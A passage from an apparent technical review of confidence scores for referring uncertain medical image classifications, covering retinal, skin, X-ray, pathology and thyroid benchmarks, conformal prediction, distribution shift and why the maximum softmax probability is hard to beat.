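| Diabetic retinopathy | DINOv2 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.190 | **0.165** |
| | RETFound-Green | **0.153** | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| | Focal loss | **0.163** | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.164 |
| Glaucoma | DINOv2 | 0.078 | 0.078 | **0.042** | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| | RETFound-Green | 0.055 | 0.056 | **0.053** | 0.071 | 0.057 |
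| | Focal loss | **0.072** | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.171 | 0.081 |

The ensemble's spread did worse than the MSP in all nine settings, and none of the nine confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Test-time augmentation did better than the MSP in four settings and worse in five. With DINOv2, it cut the AURC from 0.126 to 0.052 for macular degeneration but raised it from 0.167 to 0.184 for diabetic retinopathy. Chance variation in the test images would not explain either difference.

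For diabetic retinopathy, the best combination of model and score could accept only 6% of the images while keeping the error rate among accepted cases at 5% or less. For macular degeneration, DINOv2 could accept 4.7% of the images under the same limit with the MSP and 57.3% with augmentation.

### What the ensemble result tests

The retinal ensemble was only five final layers on one fixed network, so these nine losses do not show that deep ensembles are bad at detecting failures. A linear layer on fixed features has essentially one best solution for a given set of training images, so different random starts lead to almost the same weights. The five layers were trained on different splits of the images into training and validation sets, which probably caused most of their disagreement.

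This kind of ensemble hardly changed the predictions. With DINOv2, the AUROC for detecting disease went from 0.911 to 0.910 for macular degeneration, from 0.792 to 0.794 for diabetic retinopathy and from 0.908 to 0.902 for glaucoma. Bernhardt and colleagues combined networks that were trained separately from start to finish, and their ensembles were more accurate on all six datasets. MC dropout was similarly limited in the retinal benchmark, because the dropout was in the final layer and the rest of the network was fixed.

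The scoring method matters even more. The last two columns of the table use the same ensemble and the same averaged predictions, and differ only in how they rank cases. Ranking by the entropy of the average beat ranking by the spread in every setting, and came within 0.016 of the single network's MSP. In a two-class task, this entropy ranks cases in the same order as the MSP of the average. The retinal benchmark shows that spread is a poor score for this low-compute kind of ensemble, and that averaging its softmax outputs gains nothing over one network. The benchmark did not include an ensemble of fully trained retinal networks.

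For diabetic retinopathy, the ensemble spread of the model trained with focal loss had an AURC of 0.269, about what a random order would give. This is probably because focal loss kept the probabilities close to 0.5. If the gap between the two logits varies by 0.2 from one ensemble member to the next, the probability varies by about 0.05 when it is near 0.5, but only by about 0.01 when it is near 0.95. With an ordinary network, confident predictions therefore vary less, so the spread carries some of the same information as the MSP. The spread loses most of that information when all the probabilities are near 0.5. The MSP still ranks the cases well, because only the order of the probabilities affects its ranking.

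### What augmentation changed

Test-time augmentation changes both the predictions and the score, so a lower AURC could mean that the averaged predictions contain fewer errors, that the spread ranks the errors better, or both. Jebeli and colleagues do not report the overall error rates, but their other figures limit the range of possible values.

With DINOv2 on macular degeneration, augmentation almost certainly improved the predictions themselves. Under one ranking of the single-pass predictions, the error rate was 23.2% among the 90% of cases accepted. Those errors make up 20.9% of all cases, so the overall error rate was at least that high. With augmentation, the error rate at 90% coverage was 12.2%, or 11.0% of all cases, so the overall rate was at most 21.0%, which would require every rejected image to be wrong. If about 40% of the rejected images were wrong, as seems to be the case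 for the MSP, the overall error rate fell from about 21% to about 15%.

As a rough estimate, fewer errors account for about half of the drop in AURC from 0.126 to 0.052, and better ranking accounts for the rest. With 21% errors, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.024 and a random one 0.21, so the MSP's 0.126 is about 55% of the way from perfect to random. A ranking of the same quality with 15% errors would have an AURC of about 0.088, which is about halfway from 0.126 to 0.052. The ranking may look better simply because the remaining errors are easier to rank.

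The predictions improved, but augmentation did not help the model tell diseased eyes from healthy ones, since the AUROC for detecting the disease fell slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903. More likely, augmentation moved the predicted probabilities relative to the decision threshold. Jebeli and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which tends to raise the predicted probability of disease and produce false alarms. In the four collections that supply the test images for macular degeneration, only about 8% of images show the disease. If the test images have a similar share, most of the 21% of predictions that were wrong must have been false alarms, and a model can remove many of those just by predicting "healthy" more often.

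The RETFound-Green results support this reading. On macular degeneration, augmentation cut the model's AURC from 0.162 to 0.072, while its AUROC for the disease dropped from 0.883 to 0.810. Jebeli and colleagues take this as a sign that separating diseased from healthy eyes and ranking errors are different abilities. They are, but a shift towards "healthy" predictions could produce the same pattern and could also increase the number of missed cases. The AURC would not reveal that increase, because it counts false alarms and missed cases equally. This could be checked without extra passes by moving the ordinary classifier's decision threshold until it makes as many "healthy" predictions as the augmented one, then comparing both AURC and missed cases.

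For diabetic retinopathy, augmentation barely changed the quality of DINOv2's probabilities. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.183 to 0.182. Spread is a weak confidence score, and the predictions improved too little to offset this, so the AURC rose. Ranking the augmented predictions by their average softmax might have done better, but the benchmark does not include that combination.

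### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Jebeli and colleagues also tested split conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of a single class. Its promise is that the set will contain the right answer for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. ("Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that a system accepts.) A common version works like this:

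1. Run the classifier on labelled images that were not used for training, and record one minus the probability of the true class for each.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new image, include every class for which one minus its probability is no higher than that value.

The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the labelled images and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have been drawn in any order from the same source. Jebeli and colleagues used a fifth of their test images to set the cutoff, so this condition was close to being met. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer for 86% to 95% of the images across all models, diseases and methods. Deviations of that size are unsurprising for glaucoma, where they had at most about 170 images for setting the cutoff.

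Without the conformal step, the sets contained the right answer for 0% to 37% of the images. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the step, because DINOv2's predicted class alone would have been right for roughly 70% to 80% of the images. Most of the uncorrected sets must therefore have been empty, and Jebeli and colleagues do not explain how they built them.

The more important limitation is that, when there are only two classes, sets can reach their target by containing both. A set that contains both "healthy" and "diseased" is always right, but it amounts to a referral. For diabetic retinopathy, DINOv2 was right on at most 76% of the images, so to reach 90%, at least 14% of the sets had to contain both classes. The true share is probably higher, since some sets with both classes will belong to images that the classifier got right anyway. Jebeli and colleagues acknowledge that they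 did not systematically evaluate set size.

In the common version above, conformal prediction is not a new confidence score either. With two classes, a set contains both exactly when the MSP is at or below the cutoff, so the system refers the same cases as it would using the MSP with a suitable threshold τ. The conformal step adds a principled way to choose the threshold, with a guarantee for the average patient. That guarantee can hide large differences between patient groups. If 8% of eyes have macular degeneration, sets that contain the right answer for every healthy eye but for no diseased eye would still contain it 92% of the time.

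### Do vision-language models change the picture?

The benchmarks so far use classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models take both images and text, so a user can supply the possible answers in words. Many of them write their answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that the probability such a model reports is for the next token, not the diagnosis. Their model instead returns a probability for each answer on a supplied list, so an MSP can again be computed. They found that the reported confidence was meaningful on the tasks they tested, but they could not separate the effect of this design from the effect of the training that came with it.

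*MedJev* works in a similar way. It gives every candidate answer a score in one pass and applies softmax to the scores. Accuracy rose steeply when the model answered only the cases it was most confident about, so its MSP contains information about errors. But the study did not compare the MSP with any other confidence score, so it cannot show whether another score would work better.

The pooled result is also weak evidence about image classification, because 33,430 of the 36,286 test cases are multiple-choice questions about figures from the biomedical literature. Only 2,136 are ordinary classification, of skin lesions and of children's chest X-rays. The model was 94% accurate on the X-rays and 62% on the figure questions. If it was also more confident on the X-rays, part of the improvement came from keeping cases from an easier task, not from detecting errors within a task.

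Confidence could be scored by reordering the candidate answers several times and measuring how often the model gives the same answer, much like test-time augmentation. An answer that changes with the order deserves less trust. *MedJev* did not test this score, but it shuffled the candidate answers and ran the test again. None of the correct predictions on the chest X-rays changed, and 1.6% of those on the skin lesions became wrong. On the figure questions, 9.4% of the correct answers became wrong, while some wrong answers became right.

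*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest medical study of confidence in these models. It covers eight CLIP-type models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Such models compare an image with a written description of each class and turn the similarities into softmax probabilities. The study tested the models with several methods for improving calibration, in 546 combinations with three runs each.

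On data like the training data, the version with no calibration method had the lowest calibration error more often than any existing method. A new method proposed in the paper did better in 10 of 12 settings, but its average improvement over the plain version was only 0.8 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Confidence also depended on the wording of the class descriptions. For diabetic retinopathy, calibration was most stable across datasets with "a photo of a" and much less stable with "The DR level is".

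This resembles the softmax result, but *MVC-Bench* measures calibration, not the ranking of errors. It is therefore still unclear whether the MSP is as hard to beat in medical vision-language models as in ordinary classifiers. The researchers could help answer this by calculating failure AUROC from the saved predictions of the same 1,638 runs and adding a few competing scores.

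## Comparisons under distribution shift

Hospitals often use a classifier on images from scanners, staff and patients that its developers never saw. The classifier then tends to make more mistakes, and its confidence score has to detect kinds of mistake that were rare or absent during development. Two benchmarks by overlapping teams tested how well confidence scores detect mistakes under these conditions, the first mostly on everyday images and the second entirely on medical ones.

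### Four research fields in one test

Until Jaeger and colleagues compared their methods, four research fields had developed confidence scores largely in isolation, each with its own tests. Their aims were to detect misclassified images, detect images unlike the training data, select predictions safe enough to accept, and estimate uncertainty better. Nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch with one another, even though all three train a network to produce a confidence score. Most tests used either ordinary test images or images from classes the network had never seen, and left out shifts in between, such as blurred images or images from a new hospital.

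Jaeger and colleagues tested 12 scores on six datasets. Five contain everyday images, such as house numbers and wild animals caught on camera traps, and the sixth contains lymph node tissue. Besides ordinary test images, they used three kinds of shift:

- Corruptions: 15 kinds of image damage, each at five intensities.
- Subclass shifts: familiar classes, but with subtypes or sources missing from the training data.
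- New classes: images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, so every prediction is wrong.

They used a convolutional network (the family that includes ResNets) and then tested nine scores on a vision transformer.

The softmax scores were best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes. ConfidNet, the Deep Gamblers reserve and the confidence branch often struggled to beat the softmax scores, even on the datasets for which these methods were proposed.

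Scores from out-of-distribution detection did well only when the images were unrelated to the task. One such score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. When a vision transformer trained on house numbers was given unrelated photographs, this distance had an AURC of 4.9%, compared with 5.3% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP); lower is better. On unfamiliar subtypes of known classes in BREEDS, the MSP did better, with 10.5% compared with 15.9% for the distance. Hospitals are much more likely to encounter unfamiliar forms of known diseases than images unrelated to the task.

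The benchmark also tested whether disagreement between dropout passes, measured by mutual information, reveals gaps in what a model has learned. If it does, mutual information should be especially useful under shift. With the convolutional network, however, it did worse on all six corruption and subclass tests than expected entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the individual passes.

### Lymph node tissue from a new hospital

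Camelyon17, the one medical dataset in that benchmark, consists of small patches of lymph node tissue with or without tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. These are the convolutional network's results, averaged over ten runs:

| Score | Accuracy, familiar hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | Failure AUROC, familiar | Failure AUROC, new | AURC, familiar | AURC, new |
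|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.0% | 73.9% | 0.892 | 0.712 | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| MC dropout, averaged softmax | 95.2% | 73.6% | 0.906 | 0.700 | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet | 94.0% | 73.9% | 0.956 | 0.736 | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Deep Gamblers reserve | 96.3% | 69.5% | 0.926 | 0.656 | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Confidence branch | 89.7% | 66.9% | 0.837 | 0.631 | 3.4% | 28.2% |

At the new hospital, the classifier made over four times as many errors, and the MSP became worse at ranking them. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, so we can use it to estimate roughly how much each change contributed. For the MSP, AUGRC rose from about 0.008 to 0.090. If failure AUROC had stayed at 0.892, AUGRC would have risen to about 0.055, so the extra errors account for a little over half of the increase and the poorer ranking for the rest.

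The poorer ranking means more silent failures. Suppose again that the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that each hospital refers 20% of the correct predictions. The familiar hospitals would miss about 18% of the errors, and the new one would miss about 52%.

ConfidNet beat the MSP here on the same predictions, at both kinds of hospital. This is evidence that the features can contain information about errors that the softmax output lacks. But ConfidNet's advantage in failure AUROC shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4 at the new hospital, and it did not consistently beat the MSP on other medical data.

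Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of the five methods at the familiar hospitals but did much worse than the MSP at the new one. A developer who chose a method using only images from the familiar hospitals would have picked Deep Gamblers.

The vision transformers are a starker example of the same danger. The network used for the MSP and the one used for MC dropout were both 99.6% accurate on images from familiar hospitals. At the new hospital, the first was 83.4% accurate and the second 60.5%. Running dropout at test time may not be the cause, because Jaeger and colleagues also trained the two networks differently. After choosing the settings on validation images, they trained the first without dropout and the second with dropout and a learning rate three times as high. A developer could not have told from the familiar test images that one network would do so much worse elsewhere.

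### Four medical tasks with built-in shifts

Bungert and colleagues extended this kind of test to four medical tasks. They combined public datasets, then held back particular sources or disease variants for testing:

| Task | Images | New site or batch | New disease variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on chest X-rays | Three large public collections, using only the classes they share | All images from NIH14, or all from CheXpert | None |
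| Benign or malignant skin lesion | Four dermoscopy collections | Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, or Hospital Clínic in Barcelona | Keratosis-like lesions (benign) and actinic keratosis (labelled malignant) |
| Fluorescence microscopy of cells | One collection from 51 imaging batches | Ten of the batches | None |
| Benign or malignant lung nodule on CT | Five slices per nodule, labelled by the average rating of four readers | None | Nodules with a spiky outline, or with low texture ratings |

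They also damaged test images from every task by changing the brightness, blurring them as if the patient had moved, stretching them elastically or adding noise, each at several intensities.

For each task they used a network design that had performed best in earlier published results, and trained every network with dropout. The nine scores were the MSP, entropy, three scores from MC dropout, ConfidNet, the confidence branch and two versions of Deep Gamblers. One version uses the reserve, while the other uses the averaged softmax under dropout from a network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss.

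The table gives the AURC in percent, averaged over three runs, with the best score in each row in bold. It leaves out the three entropy scores, which were always within 0.8 points of the corresponding softmax score.

| Task | Test images | MSP | MC dropout, averaged softmax | ConfidNet | Confidence branch | Deep Gamblers, reserve | Deep Gamblers, averaged softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
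| Chest X-ray | No shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 19.4 | **14.4** |
| | Corrupted | 18.6 | **17.9** | 18.5 | 18.4 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| | New site | 23.1 | **22.1** | 22.8 | 23.5 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| Skin lesion | No shift | **0.54** | **0.54** | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| | Corrupted | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.46 | **0.89** |
| | New site | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.32 | **0.79** |
| | New variant | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | **45.5** | 46.8 | 50.1 |
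| Microscopy | No shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 10.6 | **7.5** |
| | Corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 55.0 | **54.3** |
| | New batch | 32.4 | **31.8** | 61.9 | 51.4 | 38.1 | 33.2 |
| Lung nodule | No shift | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | **4.0** |
| | Corrupted | 8.2 | **7.1** | 7.5 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| | New variant | 12.1 | **11.5** | 15.7 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 12.9 |

The choice of score usually mattered less than the shift. On chest X-rays, the MSP's AURC rose from 15.3% to 23.1% at new sites. The best score there had an AURC of 22.1%, still much worse than the MSP's on familiar images. But a poor choice could still raise the AURC considerably. On new microscopy batches, ConfidNet's AURC was almost twice the MSP's.

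Training with the Deep Gamblers loss gave the lowest AURC on unshifted images in three of the four tasks, but much of this advantage disappeared under shift. On lung nodules, its averaged softmax was best without a shift (4.0%) but worse than the MSP on both corrupted images and new variants. Similarly, on Camelyon17, the Deep Gamblers reserve did best on familiar images but worse than other scores under shift.

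Bungert and colleagues conclude that these systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use. They report substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks. The exception is skin lesions, where AURC stayed below 1.5% unless the test used new variants. Even on that task, a system can miss many cancers and still have a very low AURC if few of the lesions are malignant.

### Did anything beat the MSP?

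Bungert and colleagues write that no method from the literature beats the MSP across the range of shifts, and that the averaged softmax under MC dropout was the best method overall. In their table, the averaged softmax beats the plain MSP in eight of the 13 settings, ties in four and loses in one.

The statements are compatible only if the averaged softmax counts as a version of the baseline. Jaeger and colleagues do count it as one, calling both the plain MSP and the averaged version "softmax baselines". The methods that failed to beat these baselines are those that replace the softmax maximum with something else. ConfidNet and the confidence branch each beat the plain MSP in five of the 13 settings, and the Deep Gamblers reserve did so in four.

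Running the network several times helped a little, but replacing the maximum softmax probability (MSP) did not help consistently. At new X-ray sites, MC dropout recovered 1.0 of the 7.8 points that the MSP had lost. Some of that gain may come from more accurate predictions, which also lower the AURC. With only three runs, the smallest differences could also be due to chance.

The four ties are all on skin lesions, and they are suspicious. The MSP, the entropy and all three MC dropout scores have the same AURC to three significant figures in every skin lesion setting. The MSP and entropy must agree because there are only two classes, but the dropout scores should differ at least slightly, as they do on lung nodules, which is also a two-class task.

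Bungert and colleagues do not comment on this in their results. The most likely explanation is that dropout was not active when they tested the skin lesion network. Every pass would then give the same probabilities, and all five scores would rank the images identically, as they do in the results. If so, the benchmark contains no evidence about MC dropout on skin lesions, and MC dropout does better than the MSP in eight of nine settings and worse in the other.

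### Unfamiliar skin lesions

On the new types of skin lesion, every score had an AURC between 45% and 51%, meaning that about half of the accepted predictions were wrong, on average over all levels of coverage.

This could happen if the classifier was wrong about half the time and its scores ranked errors no better than chance, or if it was wrong less often but most confident when it was wrong. AURC alone can't distinguish these cases, and either would be bad for the hospital.

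Bungert and colleagues built a tool called SF-Visuals to look for causes. It compresses the network's features into three dimensions, so that images with similar features appear close together, and shows the images that the network misclassified with the highest confidence. In the new group, benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. The two most confident errors seemed to fit this pattern.

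A similar problem appeared when Memorial Sloan Kettering was the new site. Some of its malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those from other sites. The network placed them deep among the benign lesions, and ConfidNet gave some of the resulting errors high confidence. If the network's features make a cancer look like a typical benign lesion, a confidence score computed from those features is unlikely to be low, which helps explain why a score can fail together with its classifier.

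Most silent failures, though, were near the border between the two classes. The network's confidence should have been low for these images, so a better score might catch them. We can't tell from the plots how many it could catch, because compressing hundreds of features into three dimensions distorts distances.

### Good at one hospital, poor at another

The benchmark's averages hide reversals between similar shifts. The confidence branch outperformed every other score when Memorial Sloan Kettering was the new site, but fell behind when the new site was Barcelona.

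How well a method performed also depended on the type of shift. On chest X-rays, MC dropout made results worse on darkened images, at every intensity and for every score, but improved them on brightened images. On lung nodules, the Deep Gamblers reserve averaged over dropout passes did best on images with altered brightness and worst on noisy ones. It also did best on spiky nodules but fell behind on those with low texture ratings.

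A hospital therefore needs its own labelled images, including enough classifier errors to compare the scores. A published "new site" test isn't enough to choose one. The averaged softmax is a reasonable starting point because it was rarely far behind the best score, but the benchmark doesn't show that it will be best at any particular hospital.

### A newer ensemble on unseen scanners

Most ensembles vary only the random start and the order of the training images. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that the resulting disagreement says little about what will happen when the data change. Their method, CreDRO, gives each network a different amount of practice on difficult images:

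1. The program calculates the training loss for every image in a batch.
2. Each network learns only from a fixed share of the batch, taking the images with the highest loss. With five networks, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%.
3. For a new image, the highest and lowest probabilities from the networks form an interval for each class. The set of all probabilities consistent with these intervals is called a credal set.
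4. In a two-class task, the width of the interval is the uncertainty score. If the networks give tumour probabilities from 0.55 to 0.90, the width is 0.35.

Difficult training images may come from small groups that will be more common elsewhere, so training that focuses on these images should prepare a network for a larger shift than training on every image.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a demanding split of Camelyon17. The training images came from three centres that used one manufacturer's scanners, and the 255,968 test images came from two other centres with scanners from two other manufacturers. Over five runs, CreDRO had higher accuracy, averaged across all referral levels, than an ordinary deep ensemble or an earlier credal method. The earlier credal method's accuracy fell as it referred more cases.

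CreDRO also ranked first on the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. This measure is meant to remove the advantage of a more accurate classifier, but it does so only partly, because a perfect confidence score reaches the maximum after referring 10% of cases if the classifier gets 10% wrong, and after referring 20% if it gets 20% wrong.

The result is encouraging because the shift is realistic, but the comparison leaves out the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The ordinary ensemble was scored by disagreement, which has often ranked errors worse than the MSP of the averaged prediction. CreDRO could therefore be better than disagreement but no better than the MSP of its own averaged probabilities. The improvement could also come from the training alone, with the interval width adding nothing.

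Concentrating on high-loss images also risks concentrating on mislabelled ones, which are common in medical data. When Wang and colleagues gave 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's training images random wrong labels, CreDRO still detected unfamiliar images better than a version that emphasised random images. They didn't measure error detection in this test or repeat the test on medical images.

### A fixed threshold at a new site

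The benchmarks so far test whether a score still ranks errors well after a shift. A working system also needs a threshold, which can fail even when the ranking is still good. Suppose a new scanner lowers every confidence score by 0.1. Failure AUROC stays the same, but at the same threshold the system refers many more patients.

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested a complete referral policy on a second dataset. They developed the policy on TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of them malignant. They then applied it unchanged to 614 images from TN3K, 38.4% of them malignant.

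The classifier is an ensemble of five networks with separately calibrated probabilities. The policy first refers an image to a radiologist if the mutual information (the networks' disagreement) is above a threshold. For the remaining images, it suggests no biopsy if the probability of cancer is low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and refers the image if it is in between.

The researchers set the thresholds on held-out TN5000 images. They chose the disagreement threshold so that a target share of images, such as 80%, would pass the first step. They chose the other two so that at least 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be right.

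| | TN5000, 80% target | TN3K, 80% target | TN3K, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for cancers | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |
| Wrong predictions among accepted cases | 4.7% | 36.6% | 22.0% |

The last row comes from the published counts and treats a biopsy recommendation for a benign nodule as an error.

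The study's summary gives referral rates of 31.1% on TN5000 and 83.7% on TN3K, but these rates are for different targets. With an 80% target on both datasets, the referral rate roughly doubled, from 31.1% on TN5000 to 63.0% on TN3K.

The system referred more cases, but the error rate among the cases it accepted still rose almost eightfold at the 80% target. All of these errors were unnecessary biopsy recommendations. No cancer in TN3K received a "no biopsy" suggestion, but the system made only six such suggestions, so this is weak evidence of safety. With so few, the system also spared hardly anyone a biopsy, although 378 of the nodules were benign.

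The share of biopsy recommendations that were for cancers fell by 33 percentage points from TN5000 to TN3K, partly because TN3K has a lower share of malignant nodules. On TN5000, the policy recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant nodules and 10.4% of benign ones. At those rates, about 83% of its recommendations on TN3K would have been for cancers. The actual figure was 62.4%, because on TN3K the policy recommended a biopsy for 58.5% of malignant nodules and 22.0% of benign ones. The change in patients therefore explains about 12 of the 33 points, and the classifier's worse performance explains the rest.

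Calibration error also rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787. With these probabilities, a threshold set for 95% correct recommendations on TN5000 could not maintain that rate.

Even on TN5000, the thresholds were unstable. Sadib and colleagues repeated the process on five splits of the data, using 400 images each time to set the thresholds. The probability below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the share of images referred ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. A new hospital that sets its own thresholds on a few hundred images could have the same problem.

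TN3K is only one outside dataset, and its nodules are marked with exact outlines, while those in TN5000 are marked with boxes. The cropped images may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the scanner or the patients. A working system would also have to find the nodules itself, which this study did not test.

### Was disagreement the right score?

Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information in advance to test disagreement as a reason for referral. They compared it with the variance of the networks' probabilities and the MSP of their average, using the same predictions on TN5000. The AURC was 4.5% for mutual information, 3.6% for variance and 3.1% for the MSP. The failure AUROCs, calculated from the published AUGRC values and accuracy, were about 0.76, 0.80 and 0.83, respectively.

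The effect on the complete policy was less clear. With the 80% target, the policy referred between 30% and 32% of images, whichever of the three scores it used. The share of cancers with a "no biopsy" suggestion was 0.39% with mutual information, 0.22% with variance and 0.14% with the MSP, but these percentages represent very few patients. The policy also used the probability of cancer in its second step, so it could refer some uncertain cases that mutual information had let through.

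The researchers compared the three rankings only on TN5000. Disagreement might do relatively better after a shift, but this study cannot show whether it does.

### Why guarantees do not transfer

The retinal benchmark used split conformal prediction to build sets of possible diagnoses. This method seems to offer a solution because it has a mathematical guarantee, which depends on a simple argument about ranks.

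Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. It scores each image as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class, so a higher score means a worse prediction. If a new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among those 99 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest is therefore at least 90%. If the hospital uses that 90th score as a cutoff and includes every diagnosis that scores no higher, the resulting set will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

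In general, with *n* labelled images and an allowed error rate of α, the cutoff is the *k*th smallest number, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of labelled images, so one particular set of 99 can give a true rate a few points above or below 90%.

The argument fails when the new image comes from a different source. If a new scanner makes the classifier less sure of the true class, the new numbers tend to be higher than the old ones, and the 100 places are no longer equally likely. If only 70% of the new numbers fall below the old cutoff, the sets contain the right diagnosis 70% of the time. The hospital can't detect this without knowing the true diagnoses.

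The thyroid study shows the same failure. It targeted a 50% pass rate by setting the disagreement threshold at the median of the TN5000 values. About half of new images from the same source should therefore have passed, but only 20.5% of TN3K images did.

Jaeger and colleagues also saw a guarantee on the error rate fail. They used a method that accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping a high probability that no more than a chosen share of them are wrong. With ConfidNet scores on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 15%, the method kept the error rate within the limit on ordinary test images, but the rate began to exceed it when they corrupted the images.

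A hospital can restore the conformal guarantee by setting a new cutoff on its own labelled images, provided that later patients' images resemble them. But the new cutoff does not make the classifier more accurate. If the classifier can no longer distinguish benign from malignant nodules, many of the new prediction sets will contain both diagnoses.

A hospital can detect some failures before it has any labels. When 20.5% of images pass a threshold that should admit 50%, staff can tell within the first few hundred patients that something has changed. But a classifier can also make many more mistakes on unfamiliar images while remaining just as confident, so a normal referral rate doesn't prove the classifier is safe.

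## Why maximum softmax probability is hard to beat

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a single number from the classifier's last layer. Many alternatives use far more information, but none of them has beaten it consistently, either on familiar medical images or after a distribution shift. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

### Chow's rule

If the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities, no score could do better than the MSP. This follows from a result in C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), now called Chow's rule. Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, accepting a right one has a loss of 0, and referring a case has a loss of *c*. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that image *x* belongs to class *k*.

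1. If the system accepts the prediction *k*, it is wrong with probability $1-p_k(x)$, so that is the expected cost.
2. The cheapest prediction is therefore the most probable class. Its expected cost is $1-m(x)$, where $m(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$.
3. Referral costs *c*, so it is cheaper whenever $1-m(x)>c$, or $m(x)<1-c$.
4. The overall cost is an average over images, so choosing the cheaper option for each image gives the lowest overall cost.

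With *c* at 0.2, the X-ray with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 goes to a radiologist, because accepting it has an expected loss of 0.27, which is more than *c*. A hospital with a fixed number of referrals should also refer the cases with the lowest *m*. If it accepted one image and referred another with a higher *m*, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. Overconfidence does no harm as long as the MSP puts the cases in the same order as *m*. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that temperature scaling improved networks' calibration on CIFAR-100 but left their rankings about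 as far from perfect as before.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities are fully known, which they never are in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work in which the rule did poorly when the estimated probabilities had significant errors. So the proof explains the benchmark results only if softmax probabilities rank cases nearly as well as the true ones would.

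There is a reason to expect this. Suppose 70% of the films with a certain appearance show a pneumothorax, and a network gives all of them a probability *p* of pneumothorax. Its average training loss on these films is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Ordinary training therefore moves the softmax output towards the number that Chow's rule needs. It can still end up far from that number, for example if the network memorises its training images or if the probabilities are wrong for a whole group of patients.

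### Some errors are impossible to rank

Even perfect probabilities can't separate all errors from correct predictions. Suppose a classifier outputs the true probabilities, and its predictions have a 95% chance of being right on 80% of images and a 60% chance on the rest. It makes errors on 12% of images, and a third of those errors are in the 95% group. Its failure AUROC is 0.77, and no other score computed from the images could do better.

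Rabanser and Papernot list five things that keep a real system from a perfect ranking: ambiguous images, a classifier too simple for the task, poor ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and practical problems such as distribution shift. In their experiments, accuracy at a given coverage was lower on photographs whose human labellers disagreed more. A new confidence score for the same classifier can improve only the ranking.

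This limit helps explain why the best scores are so close together, and why a failure AUROC well below 1 doesn't prove that a better score exists. It doesn't explain why the MSP ranks near the top, because it applies to every score.

### Near-copies and better classifiers

Many competing scores are computed from the same softmax output and rank cases almost identically. In two-class tasks, the MSP, entropy, margin and DOCTOR give identical rankings, and the rankings often differ little with more classes. In *ShiftGuard*'s ten-class task, the rank correlation between the MSP and entropy rounded to 1.000. Shin and Kim compared the MSP with DOCTOR on shifted images, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With one vision transformer, the average failure AUROC was 0.854 for the MSP and 0.851 for DOCTOR.

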